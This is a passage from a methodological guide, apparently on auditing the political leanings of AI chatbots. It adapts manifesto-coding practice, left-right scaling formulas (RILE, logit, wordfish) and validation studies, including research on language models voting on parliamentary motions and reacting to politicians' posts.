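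Next comes a **linking table**, which shows where each old code went. The Manifesto Project publishes its links as software. The package described by Lewandowski, Merz and Regel (2025), in *manifestoR*, includes functions that add the post-communist and version 5 subcategories to their parent categories, so every user folds them back in the same way. For A and B, part of the table might look like this:

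| Version 1 | Version 2 | What to do with old units |
|---|---|---|
| Rent caps | Rent limits | Rename automatically |
| More nurses; more doctors | More health staff | Merge automatically |
| Market rules | Price limits; other market rules | Recode every unit |
| Cheaper public transport | Same, without fare freezes | Search for fare freezes and recode them |

The third column matters most, because it shows which changes a computer can make and which need someone to read the text. The search in the last row is the riskiest step, because searching only for the word "freeze" will miss "keep fares at today's level for two years".

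When a change requires rereading the text, the auditor codes an overlap sample under both versions, as with the 600 March units. The sample should come from both models. If model A proposes many fare freezes and model B proposes none, the new boundary would raise A's share but not B's, and a correction calculated from A's answers would be wrong for B.

The **anchor set** is a fixed set of texts with settled codes, which the auditor recodes whenever the coder or the codebook changes. About 40 answers, or 480 units, would be a reasonable start. Two people should code them and record a reason for each difficult decision. The set should include rare remedies and ambiguous sentences, because a new coder is most likely to differ on those. As with the human sample used for corrections, the auditor should not use it to choose the coding model or write its prompt.

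When the codebook changes, people update the settled codes for the affected units and keep the old ones beside them. The texts also become outdated. If models write very differently in two years, accurate coding of answers from 2026 will be weak evidence that new answers are coded accurately. The auditor can add a few recent answers each round but should report results on the original set separately.

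### When the coder changes

Human projects also lose their coders. The American project trains new ones to reproduce its earlier codes, so staff usually change gradually, with experienced people still around to explain decisions. But a coding model can disappear in a day if its developer withdraws it or, worse for an auditor, updates it without changing its name.

Switching to a better coder can still make new results incomparable with earlier ones. The stronger models that Li and Fang tested were often more likely than the cheaper ones to code arguments against economic growth as environmental protection. An auditor who upgraded from a cheaper model to a stronger one could therefore record fewer anti-growth statements and more environmental ones, even if the audited AI's output had not changed.

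Suppose coding model X coded 30 percent of A's units in March as proposing more public spending. By September X is no longer available, and its replacement, Y, codes 34 percent of the September units that way. The auditor has kept the March answers, recodes them with Y, and gets 33 percent. Three of the four points therefore come from the change of coder, and the remaining point is small enough to be chance.

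This comparison doesn't show which coder was right, so the auditor checks both against the anchor set, where public spending is 31 percent under the settled codes. X found 28 percent there, and Y finds 31. If Y also matches more of the individual codes than X did, the auditor should restate the March figure as 33 percent and say why.

Recoding the whole archive like this took the American project a great deal of work. With a language model it may take less than an afternoon of a person's time, which is a strong reason to follow the American practice whenever the old answers still exist. Nested categories are still needed, because other researchers may have only the published totals.

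The auditor should also run the anchor set at the beginning and end of each round, even if the coding model has the same name as before. Some codes will change by chance, so a single different code is not evidence that the model has changed. Running the set five times at the start would show how much variation is normal. An open model whose weights the auditor has saved is useful as a second coder, since nobody can withdraw it. If Y's results jump and the second coder's do not, the auditor has a reason to suspect Y, even if the second coder is less accurate.

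It is best not to change the codebook and the coder at the same time. If version 2 of the codebook replaces version 1 in September and coder Y replaces coder X that same month, the auditor can't tell how much of a jump in the results came from each change unless X also codes some units with version 2, or Y codes some with version 1. Y can code with version 1 at any time, because the auditor still has the old codebook, but X has to code with version 2 before it is withdrawn. An auditor who hears that a coding model will soon be withdrawn should therefore run the overlap sample that week.

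If the auditor corrects the machine's shares with a fresh human sample in each round, the series depends much less on which model did the coding, but it then depends on who coded the samples. If two students code the March sample and two others code the September one, the new pair should first code the anchor set without seeing its settled codes. The auditor should compare their results with the first pair's before attributing any trend to A.

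## Turning coded counts into positions

A coded audit produces dozens of shares, one for each remedy, but many readers will just want to know which model is further to the left. Political scientists place parties on a left-right scale by combining category counts into one score. They disagree about how to combine the counts, and the choice of method can change which of two texts ranks further to the left.

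### Three scales from the same counts

Three counts are enough to calculate the main scales. R is the number of units on the right side of an issue, L is the number on the left, and N is the total, including units on neither side. For RILE, the Manifesto Project gets R and L by counting the units in its 13 right and 13 left categories. An auditor can get them from the topic and stance codes. For example, "Cap rents" adds one to L, and "Rent caps discourage building" adds one to R.

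**RILE** is 100 × (R − L) ÷ N. The **ratio scale** is (R − L) ÷ (R + L), which leaves out everything that takes neither side. *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts* (Lowe, Benoit and colleagues, 2011) proposed replacing both with the **logit scale**, which is the natural logarithm of (R + 0.5) ÷ (L + 0.5). Adding 0.5 keeps the score finite when one count is zero.

Suppose 240 of model A's 2,400 units are on the right and 480 are on the left. Another 1,200 are caveats and background.

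| | RILE | Ratio | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,400 units | −10 | −0.33 | −0.69 |
| Without the caveats and background | −20 | −0.33 | −0.69 |
| All 2,400 units, plus 240 more on each side | −8.3 | −0.20 | −0.41 |

In the first row, RILE is −10 because left units outnumber right units by 10 percent of the whole text. The ratio of −0.33 means two-thirds of the units that take a side are on the left. The logit of −0.69 is the natural logarithm of one half, since A has half as many right units as left units.

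The second row shows how much RILE depends on the rules for caveats. Removing 1,200 units that take no side doubles the score, although A's proposals are the same.

In the last row, A has added an argument for and an argument against 240 remedies. This changes its ratio and logit scores much more than its RILE score. A chatbot's long explanations therefore distort RILE, and its lists of pros and cons distort the other two scales. The auditor can reduce the distortion from pros and cons by recalculating the score from recommendations alone, which the form code identifies.

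### Whether neutral content is moderate

RILE's supporters favour dividing by the whole text because they see unaligned material as evidence of moderation. If parties compete by emphasis, a party that gives 5 percent of its manifesto to left-wing policies and the rest to roads and sport offers voters a more moderate programme than one that gives 50 percent to left-wing policies. Lowe and colleagues discuss McDonald and Mendes's objection that scales built only from R and L fail to reflect neutral stances.

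The two approaches can differ on which model is further left. Suppose B also writes 2,400 units, of which 80 are on the right and 240 on the left. Its RILE score is −6.7, so A looks further left. But B's ratio score is −0.50 and its logit score is −1.09, which put B further left. A's answers contain more left-wing material than B's after subtracting the right-wing material, but when B takes a side, it takes the left one more often than A does.

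An auditor interested in persuasion might reasonably prefer the first comparison, since the number of claims in a conversation seems to matter so much. But I-versus-all counting describes a model's position poorly, because a chatbot's unaligned units include both background, such as "Planning offices check each application against local rules," and moderate positions, such as "A small, temporary rent cap would be a fair compromise." Both kinds affect the RILE score in the same way.

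Lowe and colleagues suggest adding a neutral category to each issue. Analysts would count it when calculating the issue's importance but not when calculating position. The audit's stance code already has a "neither" option, so auditors can report the share of neutral stances next to the position score. This keeps the information that RILE's defenders want without treating background material as evidence of moderation.

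The dispute over centrism became heated when Budge and McDonald (2012) replied for the Manifesto Project in *Conceptualising and measuring ‘centrism’ correctly on the Left–Right scale (RILE)*. They wrote that researchers use the project's data to correct centrism in other measures, including expert surveys, and that the logit scale has "grave problems". The first point is a fair defence of the data, but it doesn't address the arithmetic above. RILE could be less centrist than an expert survey and still move towards zero whenever a party adds a page that is coded as neither left nor right.

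### What happens when the counts are small

The ratio scale gives an extreme score to any text whose relevant units all fall on one side, however few there are. Benoit and colleagues, in their 2012 reply to Gemenis, compare a manifesto that has one right-wing unit among 100 and no left-wing ones with another in which all 100 are right-wing. Both score +1, the highest possible. Lowe and colleagues describe a party that has no interest in trade policy but has a few units coded under protectionism, perhaps by mistake. Those few units can move its trade score to either end of the scale.

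Lowe and colleagues begin their argument for the logit scale with how people read. If a party's last manifesto had 50 sentences for European integration and 20 against, and its new one has 50 and 21, a reader would hardly notice. If the counts went from 10 and 4 to 10 and 5, a change of policy would be more believable. The extra opposing sentence lowers the ratio of support to opposition by about 5 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second. They compare this with the perception of loudness, where the smallest difference people can hear is roughly proportional to the existing volume.

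They also compared all three scales with expert ratings, using units for and against traditional morality. Scores calculated as RILE is bunched around zero, even for parties that experts placed far apart. Many ratio scores piled up at the right-hand limit. The logit scores rose roughly in a straight line with the experts' ratings. That is good evidence for using the logit scale on manifestos. The help page for manifestoR's *RILE* (2024) function, part of the Manifesto Project's software, lists a logit version next to the standard one, so researchers can easily calculate both.

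The logit scale is less convincing for a single remedy in an audit, where one side often has no units at all. These are possible counts for rent caps among 2,400 units:

| Units for and against rent caps | RILE | Ratio | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for, 0 against | −0.2 | −1.00 | −2.20 |
| 40 for, 0 against | −1.7 | −1.00 | −4.39 |
| 40 for, 1 against | −1.6 | −0.95 | −3.30 |

A single unit against rent caps, which could be a coding mistake, moves the logit score by 1.1 points, more than the distance between A's overall score and zero. The score also depends on how many answers the auditor collects. If the auditor collects twice as many and finds 8 units for rent caps and none against, the score goes from −2.20 to −2.83, so the model looks more extreme only because the sample is larger. This effect is tiny when both counts are large, and doubling 240 and 480 changes the logit score by less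 than 0.001.

It would be safer to print the raw counts for individual remedies and use the logit scale only for groups of remedies with plenty of units on both sides. The auditor should also collect the same number of answers from each model.

Lowe and colleagues give a simple standard error for the logit scale, √(1 ÷ (R + 0.5) + 1 ÷ (L + 0.5)). For A's 240 and 480 units it is 0.08, which gives a 95 percent interval from −0.85 to −0.54. This formula assumes that units are independent. With the within-answer correlation of 0.2 used earlier, the interval widens and runs from −0.97 to −0.42. The wider interval still doesn't account for the coder's systematic errors, which make large and small shares look closer together than they are.

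### Which categories count as left or right

A better formula can't fix badly chosen categories. RILE gives each of its 26 categories the same weight and the other 30 no weight. This makes sense only if the 13 right categories tend to rise and fall together across manifestos, and the 13 left ones do too.

Dinas and Gemenis found that most of the left and right categories don't move together with the others on their side in the Greek manifestos. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the parts of a scale move together and has a maximum of 1, was 0.56 for the left categories and 0.61 for the right ones. Each group seemed to contain two separate dimensions. They then compared six published ways of calculating left-right positions from the same Greek codes. The methods often gave opposite results, so a finding that rests on only one of them is hard to trust.

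Benoit and colleagues' remedy was a narrower scale with five right categories, including free enterprise and limits on welfare, and eight left ones, including nationalisation and market regulation. It leaves out political authority and social harmony, the two categories that had made Greek communists look right-wing. On this scale, the communists, socialists and conservatives of 1996 lined up as experts had placed them. The drawback is that fewer units count. One smaller left-wing party had such a wide interval that Benoit and colleagues couldn't distinguish it from either the socialists or the conservatives.

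### Letting the texts set the weights

A researcher can also estimate from the data how strongly each category is linked to left or right. The best-known model for this is **wordfish**, which Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, first applied to the words in German manifestos from 1990 to 2005. Däubler and Benoit, in *Scaling hand-coded political texts to learn more about left-right policy content*, adapted it to policy categories. The basic equation is:

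log(μᵢⱼ) = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ

- μᵢⱼ is the number of units the model expects in text i under category j.
- αᵢ allows for the length of the text. A long manifesto has more units in nearly every category.
- ψⱼ allows for how common the category is. Most parties write more about welfare than about Marxism.
- θᵢ is the text's position, which the researcher wants to find.
- βⱼ is the category's weight. It gives the direction and strength of the link between the category and the position.

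Suppose a manifesto at position 0 would have 20 units on nationalisation, and the weight for nationalisation is −0.5. A manifesto of the same length at position −1 would have about 33 such units (20 × e^0.5), and one at +1 would have about 12. If the weight were zero, all three would have 20, and the researcher could not use the category to estimate position.

Using only the table of counts, the computer searches for the positions, weights and other terms that together make those counts most likely. The table doesn't show which end is the left, so the researcher has to set the direction, for example by requiring one known party to lie to the left of another.

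In the notes to his software package *austin*, Lowe calls the assumptions behind the original model "heroic". The model assumes, among other things, that positions lie on a single dimension, that words occur independently once the position is known, and that counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Real counts vary more than that, for example when an election makes one topic unusually prominent or a coder reads a category in an unusual way.

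Däubler and Benoit therefore use a negative binomial distribution, in which a count with expected value μ has variance μ(1 + μ ÷ φ), and each category has its own φ. If μ is 20 and φ is 10, the variance is 60, three times the Poisson value. A surprisingly high count then influences the estimated position less than it would under a Poisson model.

They tested the method by comparing its positions with expert surveys. For 546 manifestos from Western democracies since 1972, the correlation was 0.81, against 0.67 for RILE. For 759 manifestos since 1990, including those from post-communist countries, it was 0.76 against 0.64. The new scores matched the experts better than RILE did in every country they examined except Hungary, Croatia, Bulgaria and Romania, where neither measure matched them well.

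The estimated weights broadly support RILE's choice of categories, but "Political Authority: Positive" and "Constitutionalism: Positive", which RILE counts as right, and "Education Expansion", which it counts as left, did not behave as the index assumes. Political authority had already caused problems in the Greek speeches and in the tests of coders, so this is a third reason to leave it out of a left-right score. Several categories that RILE ignores were strongly linked to position. Marxist analysis and criticism of the national way of life belonged on the left, and criticism of labour groups and of multiculturalism belonged on the right.

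The method also found positions in data without any codes for support or opposition. Däubler and Benoit used 56 Belgian and 56 Danish manifestos whose text coders had sorted into 213 CAP topics. The estimated positions correlated with expert ratings at 0.74 in Belgium and 0.72 in Denmark. This supports the theory that parties compete by emphasis, because the estimates relied only on what each party wrote about. In both countries, attention to the environment tended to separate the left from the parties that wrote about law and order.

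Some of the individual weights look odd, though. In Belgium, "Handicap discrimination" was among the three most right-wing topics. In Denmark, only 12 percent of topics had a weight clearly different from zero. With 213 topics and 56 manifestos, a few topics will probably look important by chance. That does little harm to a party's total score, but any single weight may be a poor guide to what is left-wing or right-wing.

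**Wordscores** instead uses reference texts to define its scale. The researcher chooses texts with known positions, and the software scores new texts by comparing their words with those in the reference texts. A tutorial for the text-analysis package quanteda gives five German manifestos from 2013 the scores that experts assigned to the parties, then uses those manifestos to estimate the positions of the 2017 manifestos.

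If "landlord" makes up three words per thousand in a reference text scored −5 and one word per thousand in another scored +5, the word's score is 0.75 × −5 + 0.25 × 5, or −2.5. A new text gets the average score of its words. Good reference texts for a chatbot audit would be hard to find. Manifestos are the obvious candidates, but they are written to win votes, and the score would reflect differences in vocabulary between a manifesto and a chatbot answer as well as differences in politics.

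### Why these weights are hard to use on AI models

With two models and 40 remedies, an auditor has 80 counts. Wordfish would have to estimate two numbers for each remedy and two for each model, or 84 before constraints. It could fit the counts almost perfectly, but the dimension it found would be little more than a list of the ways A differs from B.

Splitting the data into 200 answers per model doesn't solve the problem. Answers about rents contain many units on housing and answers about hospitals contain many on health, so the answers would differ most by subject. Pooling 30 models' answers to the same 50 problems would be better. Even then, the main difference might be that some models list more options than others, and the software would position each model on that dimension whether or not the dimension was political.

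The auditor could apply weights estimated from party manifestos to the models' counts, but those weights describe which policies parties tend to combine. Parties that stress law and order may also favour lower taxes, while a model that recommends more police need not. With weights from the Belgian data, a chatbot that wrote at length about discrimination against disabled people would move to the right. If the auditor does borrow weights, it seems sensible to remove the strangest ones, repeat the calculation, and see whether the order of A and B changes.

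Positions may need more than one dimension, because policies on the same side of an economic scale can fall on opposite sides of a cultural one. When Däubler and Benoit estimated two dimensions, negative statements about European integration could reflect either left-wing economic views or right-wing cultural ones. Trastulli's *Two is better than one* also questions the assumption of a single left-right dimension and tests a two-dimensional index on Western European parties. A chatbot that proposed both higher public spending and longer prison sentences might score in the centre of a single scale, as might one that proposed neither.

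The same promise can signal different positions in different countries. Promising to keep a tax-funded health service is unremarkable for a British conservative party but would be radical for an American one. Manifesto scores also depend on what the election was about. Flentje, König and Marbach (2017) write in *Assessing the validity of the Manifesto Common Space Scores* that RILE makes parties appear to leapfrog one another over time, which they consider implausible. In an earlier study of more than 388 parties in 25 European countries, König, Marbach and Osnabrügge (2013) adjusted for country and election effects and found that parties moved much less. Without that adjustment, they estimate a risk of serious bias in about two-thirds of their data.

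Experts seem to agree better about what the economic left-right scale means. *A Global Scale of Economic Left–Right Party Positions* (de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) compared expert ratings from Europe, Latin America, Australia, Israel, Canada and the United States. It used vignettes, short descriptions rated by different experts, to test whether they use the scale alike. Their use of it varied across countries, but the differences were small, though statistically significant. An auditor can therefore ask in many countries whether a proposal is economically left-wing. Assuming that the same mixture of topics always has the same meaning is much riskier.

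None of these methods guarantees that a score of zero is neutral. On the three count-based scales, zero means equal numbers of left and right units, and those numbers depend partly on which remedies the codebook lists. Lowe and colleagues warn against treating zero on the logit scale as the political centre. They suggest that a centrist position would have to depend on where the parties contesting an election stand. In wordfish, researchers usually set zero at the average position of the texts, so if the only texts came from two left-leaning models, one of them would score on the right.

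An auditor who wants to measure positions against a centre has to specify which centre. For example, others can check the claim that "A is to the left of the median party at Britain's last election, coded by the same rules", but that claim doesn't imply that a model ought to match the median party.

### Asking a language model for the position

Counting has another weakness that no choice of scale will fix. "Take all rented housing into public ownership" and "Try a rent cap in one city" each add one unit to L, although a reader would place them far apart.

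In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) tried to capture this difference in intensity by having language models read for meaning. Le Mens and Gallego had earlier used language models on individual sentences, but Benoit and colleagues used them on whole manifestos. They covered 235 manifestos in 21 languages and six issues: the economy, social values, immigration, the European Union, the environment and decentralisation.

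GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote a 300 to 400 word summary in English of what a manifesto proposed on one issue. All three models then scored every summary on a scale from 1 to 7, with a written description of each point, or answered "NA" if the summary contained no position. The researchers repeated the scoring with three examples in the prompt, then averaged the resulting scores, of which there were up to 18 for each manifesto on each issue.

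For most issues, the language models' estimates had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.92 with expert ratings. That is about as high as anyone could expect, because when Benoit and colleagues repeatedly split the experts into two random groups, the two groups' averages typically correlated at around 0.90. On all six issues, the language models also agreed with the experts more closely than logit scales calculated from the Manifesto Project's codes did. Skipping the summaries made the results substantially worse.

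Decentralisation was the main exception. Experts placed parties all along the scale, but almost every manifesto favoured decentralisation. The models' scores were close to the content of the texts, so the experts were probably using other knowledge about the parties. This is encouraging for an audit, since an expressed agenda consists only of what the outputs contain. But the exception also shows the limits of a high average correlation. Language models agreed less about the order of the texts when the texts were all similar, and two chatbots may well be more alike than the parties in this study.

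A language model might have recognised a party and relied on what it already knew. Benoit and colleagues argue that if models were recalling expert scores, they would have matched the experts on decentralisation too. This is a good argument that the models didn't copy the scores wholesale, but memory may still have helped on better-known issues. They also cite Gemini's output saying it would not recall such scores, which is very weak evidence.

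When a manifesto did not address an issue, GPT-4o tended to infer a position from the manifesto's general ideology, while Claude and Gemini were more likely to report only that the issue was absent. In an audit, such an inference could attribute a view on rent caps to the audited model because it had praised public transport. The scoring prompt should forbid these inferences, and the auditor should report how often each coder answered "NA". An "NA" must never be converted to a 4, the middle of the scale, because that would record silence as a stated compromise.

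*Semantic Scaling* (2024) combines the two approaches. Language models first classify the stances in each document, which produces data like survey answers. A statistical model like those used to score exams then estimates positions from these data. The researcher chooses the dimension by choosing the stances. The method can also distinguish policy preferences from feelings about one's own group and its opponents. An audit could supply the same kind of data because it already has stance codes for each remedy. But it would again need many more than two models to estimate the weights.

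For A and B, direct placement seems most useful as a check on the counts. Three language models could score A's and B's answers about rents, with the names hidden, on a seven-point scale from full public control of housing to an unregulated market. If the counts are similar but the scores differ by two points, one model is probably recommending stronger versions of the same remedies. The auditor can then read those answers to check.

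### Profiles before totals, and ranges beside points

An auditor should start with a separate result for each issue. Lowe and colleagues recommend the same for parties and provide 21 scales on subjects such as trade, the welfare state and environmental protection. They also calculate an issue's importance separately from the party's position on it. In an audit, importance partly reflects the auditor's questions, so position is the more useful measure.

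In this example, both models have 240 units on the right and 480 on the left, and so the same overall logit score:

| | A: left / right units | A: logit | B: left / right units | B: logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 200 / 40 | −1.60 | 80 / 120 | +0.40 |
| Health | 180 / 60 | −1.09 | 300 / 60 | −1.60 |
| Crime | 100 / 140 | +0.34 | 100 / 60 | −0.51 |
| All | 480 / 240 | −0.69 | 480 / 240 | −0.69 |

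The two models disagree about housing and crime, but their totals are identical. The total also depends on the auditor's choice of questions, which is a strong reason to distrust any single score. If the audit had included twice as many questions about crime, with answers like the existing ones, A would score −0.42 overall and B −0.66. B would then look further left than A, although neither model had changed.

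If readers still need a total, the auditor can give each issue a fixed weight and publish the weights. Calculating the total with RILE and the ratio scale as well would show whether the order of A and B depends on the formula. If it does, the audit doesn't establish which model is further left.

A single score can also hide how much a model's position varies between situations. Suppose A scores −0.69 with the default prompts and between −0.80 and −0.55 across the four wordings. It scores −0.75 when the asker claims to be a progressive and +0.10 when the asker claims to be a conservative. The auditor could report a default score of −0.69 and a range from −0.80 to +0.10.

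Collecting more answers would narrow the confidence interval around −0.69, but this range would still reflect the gap between A's answers to conservatives and its answers to everyone else. The range also depends on the conditions tested, since adding another kind of asker can widen it but never narrow it. A and B therefore need identical conditions, and the report should name the condition that produced each end, as in "from −0.80 with the second wording to +0.10 for a conservative asker."

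## Testing whether the measure means what it claims

Careful coding and large samples can give model A a repeatable left-right score with a narrow interval, but an auditor who relies on it can still be wrong about A's politics. The score might instead measure, say, a habit of listing many options. Political scientists have had the same doubt about manifesto scores, and have tried to settle it by comparing the scores with other evidence about the same parties.

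### Face checks and expert surveys

The simplest check, which researchers call **face validity**, is whether the results look right to someone who knows the country. It exposed the errors that placed the Danish far-right party in the centre and the Greek communists to the right of the socialists. Face checks are quick, but they catch only errors big enough to contradict common knowledge. Researchers who use them are also tempted to question surprising results and accept expected ones without scrutiny.

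Expert surveys allow a firmer comparison. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey, for example, asks political scientists to place parties on numbered scales. If two measures of the same thing rise and fall together across many parties, they have **convergent validity**. Däubler and Benoit used this test to compare their scale and RILE with expert surveys.

Validating manifesto data on the left-right scale doesn't validate them for a single issue. Ruedin and Morales (2017), in *Estimating Party Positions on Immigration*, used 283 manifestos from 43 elections in eight Western European countries between 1993 and 2013. They measured each party's position on immigration in several ways and compared the results with pooled expert surveys.

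| Method | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Hand coding of each sentence on a five-point scale | 0.86 |
| Checklist of 19 statements, applied to the manifesto's immigration passages as a whole | 0.84 |
| Dictionary of scored keywords | 0.44 |
| Share of the manifesto's words that concern immigration | 0.42 |
| Wordfish | 0.32 |
| Wordscores | 0.27 |
| Older Manifesto Project codes | 0.21 |

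The share of words about immigration is a deliberately crude baseline. It ignores what a party wrote and assumes that parties with more to say about immigration are more hostile to it. The Manifesto Project's older codes, one of which grouped immigrants with disabled people and other minorities, did even worse. Writing for LSE, Ruedin concluded that there is "really no excuse for using the old CMP data" on this issue. That conclusion assumes that the experts know the parties.

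Auditors should borrow the crude baseline from manifesto research. If an elaborate stance score for housing matches readers' judgements no better than a count of words about housing, the coding isn't capturing stance.

Wordscores and Wordfish also had much smaller standard deviations than hand coding, so they looked more precise even though they agreed less with the experts. In Britain, though, nearly every method gave similar positions. Ruedin and Morales suggest that crowd coding may have succeeded earlier because it was tested only on British manifestos, which were an easy case. An auditor who validates a measure on one topic in English could be misled in the same way.

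The checklist took 10 to 20 percent as long as sentence coding, but the two methods can reasonably place the same party differently. Suppose a party writes at length about stopping irregular immigration and briefly welcomes skilled workers. Sentence coding classifies the party as anti-immigration because most of its sentences are. The checklist gives each sub-issue equal weight and puts the party near the centre. An auditor has to decide whether "position" should mean the balance across sentences or across sub-issues before looking for a standard to test the measure against.

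### What newspapers confirm

*Measuring party positions and issue salience with mass media and manifesto data* (Gessler and Hutter, 2026) compares the Manifesto Project's data with coded newspaper articles from 111 election campaigns in 15 European countries. Party positions in the two sources matched closely on economic, cultural and European issues, but not on democracy and corruption. Issue salience differed significantly between the sources, especially for niche parties and for less prominent issues outside economics.

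An older and smaller comparison, Helbling and Tresch's *Measuring party positions and issue salience from media coverage* (2011), studied European integration with 31 cases, each a party in one of two periods. The correlation between newspapers and manifestos was 0.65 for position and −0.07 for salience. They suggest that events and rivals change what a party talks about during a campaign, or that editors weight issues differently than parties do. Schwarzbözl, in *How party‒issue linkages vary between election manifestos and media debates*, found some support for the editors' influence. Newspapers hardly cover smaller parties on issues that voters don't associate with those parties.

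Evidence that validates a position score may not validate a salience score, so an auditor has to test them separately. The newspaper figures can differ from the manifestos without being wrong, because they measure the public debate, which no party fully controls.

### Whether experts are an independent standard

Agreement with experts is convincing only if experts and coders tend to make different mistakes. Experts may have read the manifestos themselves, and Helbling and Tresch note that expert judgements probably mix a party's rhetoric with its behaviour. Ruedin and Morales studied 283 manifestos, 16 of which didn't mention immigration. They gave these parties no position, but they think experts probably infer one from a party's general left-right reputation.

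*How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite* (Ecker, Jenny and colleagues, 2021) added a third source, surveys in which members of parliament placed themselves on the same kind of scale. The surveys had about 1,400 respondents in 2007 and 1,100 in 2009. Comparing the three sources is called **triangulation**. If they have different weaknesses, the one that agrees best with the others is probably the most accurate.

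Ecker and colleagues compared the politicians' averages with the manifesto scores using the concordance correlation, which is stricter than the ordinary kind. Suppose the politicians' averages for three parties are 10, 50 and 90, and the manifesto scores are 40, 50 and 60. The ordinary correlation is 1 because the scores lie on a straight line, but the concordance correlation is only 0.47 because the manifesto scores make both outer parties look far too moderate.

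| Agreement with politicians' self-placements | Experts | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right, ordinary correlation | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Left-right, concordance | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| European integration, concordance | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The experts did much better on the left-right scale. The manifesto scores pulled parties at both ends towards the centre, even though Ecker and colleagues used the logit scale, which was designed to avoid that problem. Some of the pull may come from how they rescaled the data. They set the most extreme manifestos to 0 and 100, so a few outliers would push all the other parties towards the middle.

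The experts' advantage also nearly disappeared on European integration. Experts had answered that question on a seven-point scale and politicians on an eleven-point one, whereas both had used eleven points for left and right. Ecker and colleagues accept that the different scales may explain part of the weaker agreement. If so, the similar question format may have raised the experts' agreement with politicians on left and right. The two groups could also agree because they share a conventional picture of where each party belongs. Experts are a useful comparison for a manifesto score, but a gap between the two doesn't prove that the manifesto score is wrong.

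### What could play these roles for a model

| Check used for parties | Possible counterpart for a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Face check | A model with a known, planted slant | Planted slants may be easier to find than natural ones |
| Expert survey | Policy specialists who rate unlabelled answers | They read the same text as the coders |
| Media coverage | Answers from ordinary conversations | The users choose the topics |
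| Votes | The model's choices between proposals | A forced choice may differ from advice |

Nobody knows a new chatbot as well as students of Danish politics know the Progress Party, so an ordinary face check would mostly compare the coding with the chatbot's reputation. A better test is to plant a slant. The auditor could instruct a copy of model A to favour rent caps in a tenth of its answers about housing, mix these with normal answers, and check whether the coding detects the difference. If it doesn't, a finding of "no slant" for A is weak evidence that A has none.

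Specialists can judge whether the coders have missed the force of an argument, and ordinary users can rate how slanted an answer seems. Neither can show whether the model's advice resembles what it would do in another task. Three studies from 2026 provide some evidence on that question.

### Placing models among parties by their votes

Parliamentary votes are a natural check on party positions because they record what parties did. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked language models to vote on 2,701 real motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. Each prompt included only the part of the motion that proposed an action. The model had to answer "for" or "against", though it could also abstain on the Spanish motions.

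To place the models among the parties, Chen and colleagues used regression to predict each party's position, as scored by the Chapel Hill experts, from its votes. They tested the method by leaving out one party at a time and predicting its position, and the predictions explained 81 to 97 percent of the variation in the experts' scores. This is also good evidence for the experts' scores, since it shows that they match how parties vote. The researchers then applied the same formula to the models' votes.

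The models scored mostly as centre-left, and in all three countries they voted most often with left-wing parties and least often with the far right. On the Dutch economic scale, they were close to the progressive parties. But on the cultural scale, which runs from libertarian to traditional, they scored about 5 to 6, while most of those parties scored 1 to 2. Those scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the models are consistently "liberal-progressive".

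A model that voted at random on every motion would probably land near the middle too, because its votes would match neither side consistently. Most of the models were small or old (the strongest was GPT-4o mini), and several gave "for" and "against" fairly similar probabilities. Placing random votes in the same space would show how much of the apparent moderation is noise.

Chen and colleagues also varied the prompt. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the options changed some votes by the smaller models and very few by the larger ones, and barely affected the overall pattern. Attributing the motion to a party had more effect, and most models became less likely to support the same motion when that party was right-wing or far-right.

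### Perplexity on party texts

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, didn't ask the models for any opinion. They measured **perplexity**, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next in a text:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P)

Here P is the probability that the model gives the whole text, and L is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a text has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, P is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

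The study covered ten models, 37 languages and three collections of political texts, including the Manifesto Project's own corpus. Because longer texts are easier to predict, Lerner and Yvon sampled texts of similar length from each party. For the manifestos, they also divided by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. They then ranked five party families in each of ten languages, giving 4 points for the most predictable family and 0 for the least. Equal treatment would give each family an average of 2.

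| Party family | Average points, range across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

The perplexity ranking looks more like a preference for large, established parties than for the left. If perplexity measured a left-wing preference, the socialist parties should have had lower perplexity than the conservatives. In European Parliament speeches, the main centre-left and centre-right groups were also the most predictable, ahead of the Greens and the liberals. The simplest explanation may be that established parties produce more text, and more conventional text, for models to learn from.

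A model can also predict an argument well without recommending it. The study is still relevant to an audit because, across the eight party groups in the European Parliament, the groups whose texts had lower perplexity generally got better translations. The correlation ranged from −0.26 to −0.88 depending on the model and the measure of translation quality. With only eight groups, each correlation is a rough estimate, but all of them are negative.

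### Reactions to politicians' posts

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to ordinary political talk. It used 4,600 X posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, with 100 from the governing side and 100 from the opposition in each country. The posts were translated into English where necessary, and nine models were tested on them with seven prompts. Five prompts were multiple-choice questions about the post. In the other two, the model wrote either a reply to the politician or a comment to post with a quotation of the original. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, judged whether each text supported or opposed the post. When people checked its judgements, it was right on 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments.

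Some of the stances were clear. GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 4 and opposed 17 of the 100 posts from Russia's ruling side, but consistently supported 42 and opposed 2 of the Russian opposition's posts. Most models favoured the American Democrats' posts over the Republicans'. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never consistently opposed anybody in the five countries for which the paper reports results, which looks more like a tendency to agree than a political view.

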